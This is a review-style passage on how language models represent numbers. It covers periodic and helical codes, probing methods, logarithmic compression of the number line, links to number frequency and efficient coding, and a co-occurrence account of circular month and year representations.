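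Current evidence barely distinguishes the helix from the digit code, and the two groups that reported them may well have found much the same structure. If the tens digit has its own circle of ten points, a Fourier transform places about 97% of that circle's power at period 100. Conversely, on a smooth circle of period 100, the numbers from 340 to 349 all lie within 16.2° of their midpoint. The ten midpoints are 36° apart, so a probe can read the tens digit correctly if there is little noise.

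Both papers also found a break at 100. In GPT-J, the numbers jump sharply there along the direction in which they vary most, and Levy and Geva's plot of Llama 3 8B shows 0 to 99 on one arc and the remaining numbers on another. Numbers gain a third digit at 100, but it has no special role in arithmetic. Since 99 and 100 are single tokens in both models, the break must come from how people use these numbers. It could reflect notation, or people using two-digit and three-digit numbers for different things.

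### Exact decoding, with one exception

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argued that earlier linear probes had low accuracy because of flaws in the probes, not because models represent numbers imprecisely. They examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

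Each number has only one embedding, so a probe can't learn 347 from examples and has to work out what its embedding should look like from those of other numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues therefore built a fixed set of waves into the probe. For a number i, let s(i) be the list of their sines and cosines at i. Given an embedding e, the probe gives each i the score

score(i) = (W_out · s(i)) · (W_in · e)

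and picks the number with the highest score. The matrices W_in and W_out are learned, but s(i) comes from a formula, so the probe can name numbers that were not in its training set.

The probe's accuracy on such numbers was near-perfect in most of the models. In Llama 3 1B it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. It consistently did better than linear and logarithmic probes and one based on binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero when Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors, so its success depended on structure in the original embeddings.

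This shows that the models represent numbers precisely, and the precision has some practical effect. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four misread embeddings in Llama 3 1B to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. However, the waves in the probe have no special connection with periods 2, 5 and 10, so its success shows that the embeddings vary regularly with n, but not that this regularity comes from base ten.

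The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings had little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can evidently do arithmetic well without the pattern in its embeddings, perhaps because later layers make up for it. The smaller OLMo 2 models do show the pattern, and models in one family usually share a tokenizer and most of their training text, so the text alone probably doesn't determine whether the pattern appears. Kadlčík and colleagues don't identify what was different about the 32B model.

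### How similar the embeddings are

Several of the same researchers then directly compared eight models from the same three families in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). A revised version, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, appeared in July 2026 at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Its abstract describes the number representations as almost perfectly universal and broadly interchangeable.

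Part of the evidence for this comes from Štefánik and colleagues, who calculated how similar the vectors for each pair of numbers are within one model, did the same for another model, and correlated the two lists. Comparing vectors directly between models would be meaningless, because two models can store the same structure in different coordinates. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens that the models share, though the Phi models matched the others less well.

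They also ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all the models. Two random lists of 63 would share only about eight, since there are about 500 frequencies to choose from. However, the perfect agreement is partly a result of the cutoff, because they chose 63 as the largest number at which all the models agreed. The agreement is also weaker evidence about residues than it might seem, because any embedding that changes smoothly with a number's size has most of its power at long periods. Much of the agreement could therefore come from a shared number line.

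The claim of interchangeability rests mainly on tests within individual models. A probe trained on all but one of a model's layers could read numbers from the missing layer with 95% to 100% accuracy, except at the first and last layers. Probes also worked on numbers in recipes, dates, diagnostic codes and word problems, mostly with over 90% accuracy. Probes trained on such text still worked on bare sums, but those trained on sums did not transfer well to text. This is good evidence that a model uses one consistent code for numbers. It is weaker evidence that different models share a code, because matching similarities and frequencies don't guarantee that one model could use another's vectors.

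"Universal" is also too strong a word for a result found in three families of models trained mainly on English. The revised paper excludes models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, which leaves out OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

### What a shared structure implies about its cause

Any frequency would work for addition mod 113, but language models from different developers repeatedly end up with periods 2, 5 and 10. Chance is unlikely to explain this agreement, so something the models share must favour those periods, though there may be more than one cause.

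Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a close match could be evidence that the structure results from the architecture and the optimization process, but these can't be the whole explanation. Before training, a network has a random vector for each token, and nothing in its design marks 347 and 348 as neighbours. If someone swapped the two tokens throughout the training text, their trained vectors would on average be swapped too. Any pattern in numerical order must therefore come from the text, as split by the tokenizer. The architecture and optimizer can still affect whether a network learns the pattern, as weight decay did in Nanda and colleagues' work.

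Explanations based on the frequency, context, notation or arithmetic of numbers in the training text all predict that models will have similar number embeddings, because they were trained on similar collections of mostly decimal text. The models that Štefánik and colleagues compared also all have single tokens for 0 to 999. Near-universal embeddings are about equally likely under all four explanations, so they don't favor any one of them, and comparing more English models wouldn't help. Štefánik and colleagues propose studying models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese, where large numbers go up in steps of ten thousand. This would better test some effects of notation, but both languages still count in tens, so periods 2, 5 and 10 would be just as natural.

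The same paper contains one hint that contexts can be enough to produce a circle. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a wave-based probe to the months of the year, leaving out one month at a time. In each of the six models tested, it correctly identified 11 of the 12 missing months. The names of the months have no digits, and people seldom do sums with them, but they do mention neighbouring months together. This result is only suggestive, because there are so few examples and the probe assumes waves from the start.

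Fu and colleagues have since reported spikes in networks that are not transformers, in simple word embeddings, and in raw counts of numbers, which involve no network.

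## Number frequency and the compressed number line, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have linked how often numbers appear in text to how accurately language models handle them and how tightly the models pack large numbers together on their number line. The correlations are strong, but common numbers also tend to be small, short and round, so it is hard to tell whether frequency or one of these other properties matters. Almost none of the evidence comes from changing how often numbers appear in the training text and training a new model.

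### Accuracy on common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy at arithmetic with how often each number appeared in their training text. They tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller GPT-Neo models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, an 800 GB collection of English documents. Because the Pile was public, they could count every integer of up to six digits in it. They then gave the models a few worked examples and tested them on addition and multiplication, among other tasks. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of terms than for the least frequent tenth.

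Frequency may not be the cause of this enormous gap, because small and round numbers are both common and easier to work with. 20 × 7 would probably still be easier than 83 × 7 for a model trained on 20 and 83 equally often.

Counting is a slightly cleaner test. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the right answer was a common number, such as 30, than when it was a less common one, such as 29. Difficulty doesn't explain this result, since a list of 30 items is no easier to count than a list of 29. But GPT-4 may just have been biased towards common answers, in which case the result would tell us little about how it represents either number.

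*Pythia* (2023) tracked the link between number frequency and arithmetic accuracy during training, using models of different sizes with many saved checkpoints. For each first number in a sum, it compared average accuracy with how often that number had appeared in the training data so far. A correlation emerged only in the larger models. This is not very surprising, because a small model that gets nearly every sum wrong can't do much better on common numbers.

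The closest thing to an experiment on frequency used names instead of numbers. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch and asked them questions such as which of two countries is larger. A few countries account for most of the mentions in ordinary text, and larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation on logarithmic scales is 0.62). Early in training, the models chose the country with more mentions. Later they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question. They learned to answer correctly only if example comparisons made up at least about 0.1% of their training data.

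Chan and colleagues then selected training text that mentioned every country about equally often. The early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. So the distribution of names in the data affects how a model compares sizes, at least early in training. But selecting different passages also changes the topics of the text, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not examine how the models represent numbers.

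Their result still suggests a problem for studies of numbers. Since larger numbers are usually rarer, a model could often identify the larger of two numbers by picking the one that appeared less often in its training data. Good performance on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a model has a number line.

### Logarithmic or linear spacing

*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) found that the spacing of number embeddings in ALBERT, a family of small language models, was closer to logarithmic than linear. It suggested that number frequency might be the reason, citing Benford's law. But it covered only numbers with their own token, which limits the range of number sizes.

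AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested a wider range of numbers in six models. They chose numbers close to successive powers of ten and put them in prompts that repeat each number, such as "12=12, 985=985, 103=103, 1004=". They recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these hidden states vary most. Their positions along that direction form a candidate number line.

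To describe the spacing, they measured the steps between one power of ten and the next, and fitted the ratio β by which each step exceeds the one before. On a logarithmic line the steps are equal, so β is 1. On an evenly spaced line each step is ten times as long as the last, so β is 10. If a number's position is proportional to n^b, then

b = log₁₀ β

An exponent b of 1 means linear spacing, values near 0 mean nearly logarithmic spacing, and negative values mean even stronger compression. AlQuabeh and colleagues also tried partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that best follows the numbers' actual values.

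| Model | β from PCA | b | β from PLS | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | −0.08 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | −0.27 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | −0.24 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.02 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.12 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

With PCA, the spacing is close to logarithmic in every model, although the figure for Llama 3.1 8B means little because its numbers were poorly ordered (a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the others). With PLS, the spacing ranges from nearly logarithmic to linear. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that PLS distorts the spacing because it uses the true values. The objection is fair, since the largest numbers dominate any fit to raw values. But the number line PCA finds isn't necessarily the only one, because a vector with thousands of coordinates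 can contain several directions that order numbers by size, each with its own spacing.

Length is a more serious problem. A number's digit count rises with its logarithm, so a model that encoded only length would appear to have a logarithmic number line. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings with the same token lengths as the numbers. The main direction accounted for 31% to 60% of the variance for numbers and only 16% to 24% for letters, so numbers do have additional structure. But in Pythia 2.8B the letter strings were also well ordered (0.89, compared with 0.94 for numbers) and had almost the same β (0.53, compared with 0.54). Length might explain most of the compression in that model, but it can't in GPT-2 Large, where the letter strings had almost no order.

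Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly differs from logarithmic spacing mostly in wording. They used numbers with 2 to 10 digits and, for numerical stability, trained every probe to predict log₂(n) instead of n. They called the encoding linear because a small neural network predicted log₂(n) no better than a linear probe did. They showed that a weighted sum of the coordinates of a model's internal representation gives a number's logarithm, which fits well with a logarithmic number line.

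In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, Zhu and colleagues' probes gave similar predictions for all numbers with the same number of digits, as if the model had encoded little besides length. By layer 10, the predictions were close to the correct values. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate.

It is less clear that models use this line to add. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the hidden state at the final 8 with one from the number 9999. A probe can read the whole number at that position, but the answer only rose from 6912 to 6913, as if just the last digit had changed. But pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction while the model wrote its answer made the answer larger in up to 73% of cases. The line seems to matter more for producing the answer than for reading the numbers to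 be added.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) recorded individual neurons in 17 models while varying a number from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with size. With a method that allowed for other response shapes, they also found neurons in every model that respond most to a particular size and less to numbers on either side. Among the best-tuned neurons, these were common in Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare or absent in Qwen models. The vectors as a whole can still form a steady number line, because many neurons with different preferred sizes can jointly encode a position.

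### Distances among 26 numbers

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to settle the question with methods from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perception. Weber's law, from the nineteenth century, states that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 should also barely be able to tell 100 from 120. Logarithmic spacing produces this result if every position on the number line is read with the same imprecision.

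Cacioli inserted 26 numbers into five sentences each and averaged the hidden states for each number, which gave one vector per number and 325 pairwise distances. He compared these distances with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. In the best-fitting layers of Llama 3 8B, the logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, and the plain differences explained 14% to 32%. The base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, had equally strong logarithmic structure, so the pattern comes from pretraining.

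He also tested durations and physical distances. In the upper 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing in all 96 combinations of model, layer and type of quantity. This is strong evidence against even spacing, though not as strong as 96 out of 96 might seem, because only 32 of the combinations involve plain numbers and neighbouring layers of one model tend to have similar vectors. For durations, a fitted power function fitted better than the logarithm in 13 of 32 layers.

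When Cacioli argues that his results are compatible with earlier work, he says Zhu and colleagues found that a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the two, and their probes predicted logarithms, so there was little conflict to explain.

The study's list contains every number from 1 to 10, but 15 of the 16 larger numbers are multiples of ten, and the other is 15. The results therefore provide little evidence about where a model places numbers such as 347, or about periodic features. All the multiples of ten share a point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so these circles add nothing to the distance for 120 of the 325 pairs.

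Cacioli planned to check for periodic patterns only if his models of spacing explained less than 20% of the variance in most layers. They always passed that threshold, so he never ran the check. He concludes that there was no evidence of leftover periodic structure, but a good logarithmic fit does not rule out circles alongside the line, and even the best fits left at least 12% of the variance unexplained.

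His controls are more informative. Differences in log size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in distances on their own, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits, so length explains only a small part of the pattern in these models. Another control addresses frequency directly. If count(n) is proportional to n^(−a), then

log count(n) = constant − a · log n

A model that recorded only how common each token is, on a logarithmic scale, would therefore have a logarithmic number line without representing size at all. To test this, Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns that the model gave similar probabilities. The distances between the nouns correlated with differences in meaning (0.41 to 0.66) but barely with differences in frequency (0.04 to 0.17).

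This makes it unlikely that the number line is just a record of frequency. The control isn't conclusive, because nouns differ much more in meaning than numbers do, and those differences could hide an effect of frequency. A sharper test would use numbers of almost the same size but very different frequency, such as 99, 100 and 101, but Cacioli's list has no such group. People write 100 far more often than 99 or 101, so if the line followed frequency, 100 would lie far from both.

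### What efficient coding predicts

The frequency of numbers may determine how they are spaced along a line that encodes their size. This idea comes from efficient coding, a neuroscience theory that a system with limited capacity should devote most of it to the inputs it receives most often. Researchers have used this theory to explain responses in the eyes of flies and Weber's law in people.

Wu and colleagues give a short derivation for numbers. Suppose a model places each number n at a position φ(n) on a line from 0 to 1, and that noise of constant size σ blurs the positions. The steeper φ is near n, the further apart the neighbours of n lie, so the number of distinguishable positions near n is proportional to φ′(n)/σ. If training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to their frequency p(n), the best arrangement maximises

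∫ p(n) · log(φ′(n)/σ) dn, subject to ∫ φ′(n) dn = 1

The constraint fixes the line's length, so giving more room to some numbers leaves less for others. Because of the logarithm, each addition of room at n helps less than the last. The gain from a little extra room at n is p(n)/φ′(n), and at the optimum this must be the same for every n, or the model could do better by moving room to where the gain is larger. So φ′(n) is proportional to p(n), and a number that people write twice as often gets twice as much room. This makes φ(n) the cumulative distribution, the share of all occurrences that are no larger than n.

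With counts proportional to n^(−a), and treating n as continuous from 1 upwards, this gives

φ(n) ∝ ln n if a = 1, and φ(n) ∝ (n^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a) otherwise

When the exponent a is 1, the spacing is exactly logarithmic and Weber's law holds. In general, the fitted exponent b should equal 1 − a, and the smallest noticeable difference should grow as n^a.

To test whether text meets this condition, Cacioli counted 6,046,515 integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. He found a = 0.773, much lower than the exponents of about 1.6 and 2 from the British National Corpus and digitised books, which means that frequency falls more slowly as numbers grow. If he counted only numbers written in digits, that would explain part of the difference, because writers spell out many small numbers.

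An exponent of 0.773 predicts positions proportional to n^0.227, up to a constant. Cacioli considers this close enough to logarithmic, saying that any exponent a between 0.5 and 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. The table shows how well that claim holds on a line with 1 at position 0 and 1,000 at position 1.

| a | b = 1 − a | Position of 10 | Position of 100 | Share of the line above 100 |
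|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0.773 | 0.227 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 2 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1% |

All these lines from 0.5 upwards are compressed, but by very different amounts. The numbers above 100 would take up 71% of the line at one end of Cacioli's range and 7% at the other. Even at the measured value of 0.773, the line would depart noticeably from Weber's law. If the smallest noticeable difference were 20% at 10, it would be only about 7% at 1,000.

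### How well the prediction fits

Cacioli's fitted exponent was about 0.01 in every model he tested, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which he added later. Under the theory, this would require a = 0.99, not 0.773. The models therefore compress large numbers more than the OpenWebText counts predict. AlQuabeh and colleagues' PCA results correspond to values of a between 0.88 and 1.27.

Cacioli suggests that networks can compress numbers more than brains do because they don't have a brain's energy constraints, or because numbers have to share a crowded space with everything else the model represents. Neither idea explains why the spacing is almost exactly logarithmic. Finding the same exponent of 0.01 in different models could simply mean that the fitting procedure had reached its lower limit, in which case the true exponent might be zero or negative. The number line may also be curved. If so, the straight-line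 distance between 1 and 1,000 is shorter than the path along the curve, which makes large numbers look more compressed than they are.

The counts may also be wrong for these models, because they come from OpenWebText and Meta and Mistral trained on different text, which could have a different exponent. Published counts give values of a from below 0.8 to about 2, which predict anything from moderate compression to a line with nearly all numbers above 100 bunched together at the end. The spacing in the models falls within this range, but the range is so wide that few results would contradict the theory.

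The prediction also depends on what training rewards. If the goal were to minimize the average squared error in a number's value, with the same noise and the same fixed length, the optimal φ′(n) would be proportional to the cube root of p(n). An a of 0.773 would then give positions proportional to about n^0.74, which is much closer to linear. Language models are trained to predict tokens rather than to meet either goal, so the value of telling 900 from 901 depends on how often the difference changes what comes next. Efficient coding also assumes a single line of fixed length, whereas models have thousands of coordinates.

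Years could provide a better test because recent years are more common than earlier ones, so efficient coding predicts that they should be further apart. AlQuabeh and colleagues measured hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B just before it answered questions about celebrities' birth years. They divided the answers into four groups from earliest to latest and found that each step between groups was about half as long as the one before. This appears to contradict the prediction, but if the groups contained equal numbers of people, the later ones probably covered fewer years, which alone would shorten the steps.

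In people and animals, estimates of a quantity vary more as the quantity grows, roughly in proportion to its size. A follow-up study, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), tested whether models also share this feature of perception by measuring how much each number's hidden state varied across the five sentences. The spread was smaller for larger numbers in every upper layer of all three models. Along the main direction of the number line in the assistant version of Llama 3 8B, it fell as about n^(−0.19), so the spread for 1,000 was roughly a quarter of the spread for 1.

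The spread also correlated at about 0.84 with the logarithm of a number's frequency in text. Cacioli suggests that common numbers appear in more varied contexts, so context affects their vectors more. This is plausible, but size and frequency are so closely related among these 26 numbers that either could explain the spread. Five sentences are also too few to measure the spread precisely, and the changes between them are a response to context, not random noise. Still, the result shows that logarithmic spacing in a model need not come with the pattern of variation that accompanies it in animals.

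Cacioli acknowledges that his evidence is correlational. He measured one exponent for one collection of text and compared it with models that all had similar spacing. Researchers would at least need frequency to vary to show that it affects spacing. Durations and distances also had logarithmic spacing, but he did not count how often they appear in text.

### Comparing training collections

In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented training collections. They fitted a power law, N^−a, to the counts from each collection (the paper writes it as N^α, so α = −a). They then measured the number lines of nine base models trained on those collections, using PCA and a scaling factor β, which is smaller when compression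 is stronger. Where frequency fell more slowly with number size (smaller a), β tended to be larger and the number line less compressed.

This is the most direct evidence so far that frequency affects spacing in models trained on ordinary text, and the association has the direction that efficient coding predicts. If β has the same meaning as in the earlier paper by AlQuabeh and colleagues, which shares authors with this one, the theory also predicts its value:

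β = 10^(1−a)

This version of efficient coding predicts a β of about 1.6 when a is 0.8, and about 0.6 when a is 1.2. The abstract reports the direction of the association but not its size. A weaker or stronger relationship than predicted would still suggest that frequency matters, but it would count against this version of the theory.

The number of collections is a more basic limitation. Models trained on the same text share the same a, so nine models provide only four different values. Even a perfect match to the predicted order would occur by chance one time in 24. The collections must also differ in other ways that could affect β. One with more code or scientific writing, for example, would probably contain more large numbers and use them in different contexts. The models may also differ in size, tokenizer and length of training. Awad and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

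They also report that models with less compressed number lines are better at judging which of two numbers is larger. The wider spacing may help, but something else could cause both the clearer number line and the higher accuracy. Cacioli's results suggest that spacing alone doesn't determine performance. The fitted exponent was the same in three models, but Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B compared numbers written in digits almost perfectly, while Mistral 7B scored 50% because it chose answers by their position. In an early layer of Llama, shifting hidden states along the number line affected comparisons about four times as much as a random shift did, but in the layer with the strongest logarithmic structure it had only 1.2 times the effect.

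If frequency does cause the compression, efficient coding is one possible reason. Another is that the model may have had too few examples of large numbers to learn to tell them apart. In that case, the compression should weaken with more training, whereas under efficient coding it should remain as long as capacity is limited. Researchers could test this by measuring β at different checkpoints of the same model. Chan and colleagues found that frequency influenced their models' answers most near the start of training, which gives some reason to expect changes across checkpoints.

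The contexts in which numbers appear could also produce logarithmic spacing, even if all numbers were equally common. People often treat numbers in terms of ratios. They round 1,003 to 1,000 but not 4 to 1, although both changes are 3. Large numbers that differ by one therefore appear in nearly identical contexts, and separating them would do little to improve a model's predictions. For facts, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that how often the relevant terms appear together correlates with how linearly a model encodes the relation between them.

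Frequency and context are hard to separate by comparing existing collections, because a collection with more large numbers also has more of the situations in which people use them. Efficient coding predicts how much room each number should get once the numbers are in order, but it doesn't explain the order, so context is still needed.

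## A theory of how co-occurrence produces circles and lines, February 2026

If two numbers appear in similar contexts, a model may learn similar vectors for them, but this doesn't explain why the vectors form a circle or a smooth curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from how often words appear near one another. It covers months, years and places, not integers. Months are the easiest case, and researchers already knew that language models represent them in a circle.

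### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into a large set of reusable directions, and grouped similar directions together. In GPT-2, they found groups that placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months.

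Mistral and Llama 3 8B use their circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Engels and colleagues moved one day's representation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole hidden state from a question about the other day.

However, calendar arithmetic is probably not the reason the circles exist. GPT-2 has a circle for the months but answered only 10 of 144 questions about them correctly, while Llama answered 143 correctly. Llama and Mistral also had only trivial accuracy on the same kind of sum written with numbers, such as 5 + 3 mod 7.

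It is also doubtful that the circles represent continuous time. Engels and colleagues saw "very late on Monday" shift slightly towards Tuesday, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the days behave more like seven separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving the hidden state along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. A theory of these circles therefore has to explain the positions of the words for the seven days or twelve months, but not necessarily the points between them.

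### From co-occurrence to vectors

Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from nothing but which words appear near one another. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which i and j appear close together. By chance alone, this would be P(i)·P(j). The strength of the association between the two words is

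M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)) / (½ · (P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)))

M is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 for two that appear together twice as often as chance predicts. It ranges from −2 to 2. Some of the same researchers had shown in earlier work that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products match M. The values of M for all pairs of words therefore determine how the vectors are positioned relative to one another.

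Each eigenvector of this table gives every word one coordinate. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, that is only scaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A word's coordinate is its value in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with large eigenvalues spread the words out the most.

If M for two months depends only on the interval between them, January and February have the same value as June and July, or December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table is then the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines, because multiplying by it replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of the values at fixed distances, using the same weights for every month. When the values form a wave, the result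 is a sum of shifted copies of that wave, which is a wave with the same period.

### A twelve-month example

Suppose the strength is 3 for a month with itself, 2 for neighbouring months, 1 for months two apart and 0 for all others. (The scale is arbitrary, as real values of M can't exceed 2.) Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and take the wave cos(30° · m), which goes round once a year. Its value is 1 in January, 0.866 in February and December, 0.5 in March and November, and 0 in April. Multiplying by the table gives

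January: 3 × 1 + 2 × (0.866 + 0.866) + 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 7.464

February: 3 × 0.866 + 2 × (1 + 0.5) + 1 × (0.866 + 0) = 6.464

The second result is 7.464 × 0.866, so both months' values have grown by the same factor. The other ten months work the same way, and the eigenvalue is about 7.46. For a wave that goes round k times a year, it is

λ(k) = 3 + 4 · cos(30° · k) + 2 · cos(60° · k)

| Times round per year | Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors |
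|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.46 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

The constant eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue, but it gives every month the same coordinate. Researchers remove it by subtracting the average vector before they plot anything. That leaves the once-round pair, a cosine and a sine with the same eigenvalue, as the strongest. Together they place month m at

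√(7.46/6) · (cos(30° · m), sin(30° · m))

These twelve points lie in calendar order, 30° apart, on a circle of radius 1.12. Plotting the first two PCA components shows this circle, which accounts for 55% of the variance.

The pair that goes round twice a year accounts for another 30%. It turns 60° a month, so January and July share a point, and on its own it would show only six positions. Plotting one of its coordinates as height above the circle puts the months on a saddle shape, which researchers compare to a Pringle.

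Symmetry guarantees that the coordinates are waves, and the strengths of the associations determine which waves dominate. The slow wave is the strongest here because neighbouring months co-occur the most and have similar values on it, so their contributions add up. On the fastest wave, neighbours have opposite signs, so their contributions subtract and the eigenvalue is only 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. If months six apart had a strong enough association, the twice-round pair would overtake the once-round pair.

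### Years and the open curve

Years don't wrap round, so in a set from 1700 to 2020 the first and last years have neighbours on only one side, and a wave need not have the same value at both ends. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for strengths that fall exponentially with the interval Δ between years, as exp(−Δ/σ), where σ sets how quickly they fall. They place the first year at −1 and the last at 1.

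The coordinates are still sines and cosines, apart from a constant shift, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. When σ is 1, the strongest completes about 0.65 of a cycle and the next about 1.05. The first coordinate therefore mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, while the second rises and then falls. Plotted against each other, they trace an open horseshoe. Faster waves add ripples, but they are weaker, since a wave of frequency k has amplitude

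a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

The same mathematics explains why a linear probe can read a year off vectors that lie on a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding more waves improves the approximation. For evenly spaced words on a loop, Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on the probe's squared error that roughly halves when the number of components doubles. An accurate linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model stores numbers along a straight line.

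### Tests on text and on models

To see whether real text has this symmetry, Karkada and colleagues computed M from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted pairs of words at most 16 words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. For both months and years, M depended mainly on the interval, and an exponential curve fitted it well.

They then calculated embeddings directly from M. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much as predicted. They left May out when choosing the axes, because "may" is also a verb. The curve had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

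*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked the result for months on a smaller Wikipedia collection of 17 million words. The interval alone explained 87% of the variance in M between pairs of months. Successive months were typically 31° apart on the circle that the months go round once and 66° apart on the circle they go round twice, close to the predicted 30° and 60°.

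These tests are good evidence that the text is nearly symmetrical, but weaker evidence about training, because the embeddings come from the same table that the theory uses. For a more independent test, Karkada and colleagues gave phrases such as "In the year 1776" to Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years a similar open curve. With enough context, May also appeared in its proper place.

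But the match was not perfect. Gemma splits years into single digits, and years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar hidden states. The interval between two years doesn't predict this periodic pattern, which comes from the way the tokenizer splits decimal numbers, at least when researchers read the hidden state at the last digit.

### The circle without month pairs

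If the circle came only from months appearing together, it should vanish without those pairs. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the table, setting M to 0 for every pair of months. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they did not retrain on filtered text. Deleting those sentences would be a slightly different test, because it would also remove some of the other words that appear with months.

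With embeddings of 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly matched the deleted values. Even a table of just the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. The number words "one" to "seventeen" could not replace the seasonal words, because each number word appears about equally often near every month.

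The explanation is that the time of year affects many words at once. "Ski" is more common in passages about winter, and so is "December", so the two words are associated. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a hidden variable. If word i is most common at time t(i), its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t(i)))

where g has the same shape for every word and averages 0 over the year. If words otherwise occur independently of one another, averaging over the year gives

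P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · (1 + K(t(i) − t(j)))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) · g(u + Δ). For example, suppose each word's frequency follows a cosine that peaks at 50% above its average. Two words that peak at the same time then co-occur 12.5% more often than chance predicts, and words that peak half a year apart co-occur 12.5% less often. The association depends only on the interval between the peaks, so the symmetry no longer has to be assumed separately.

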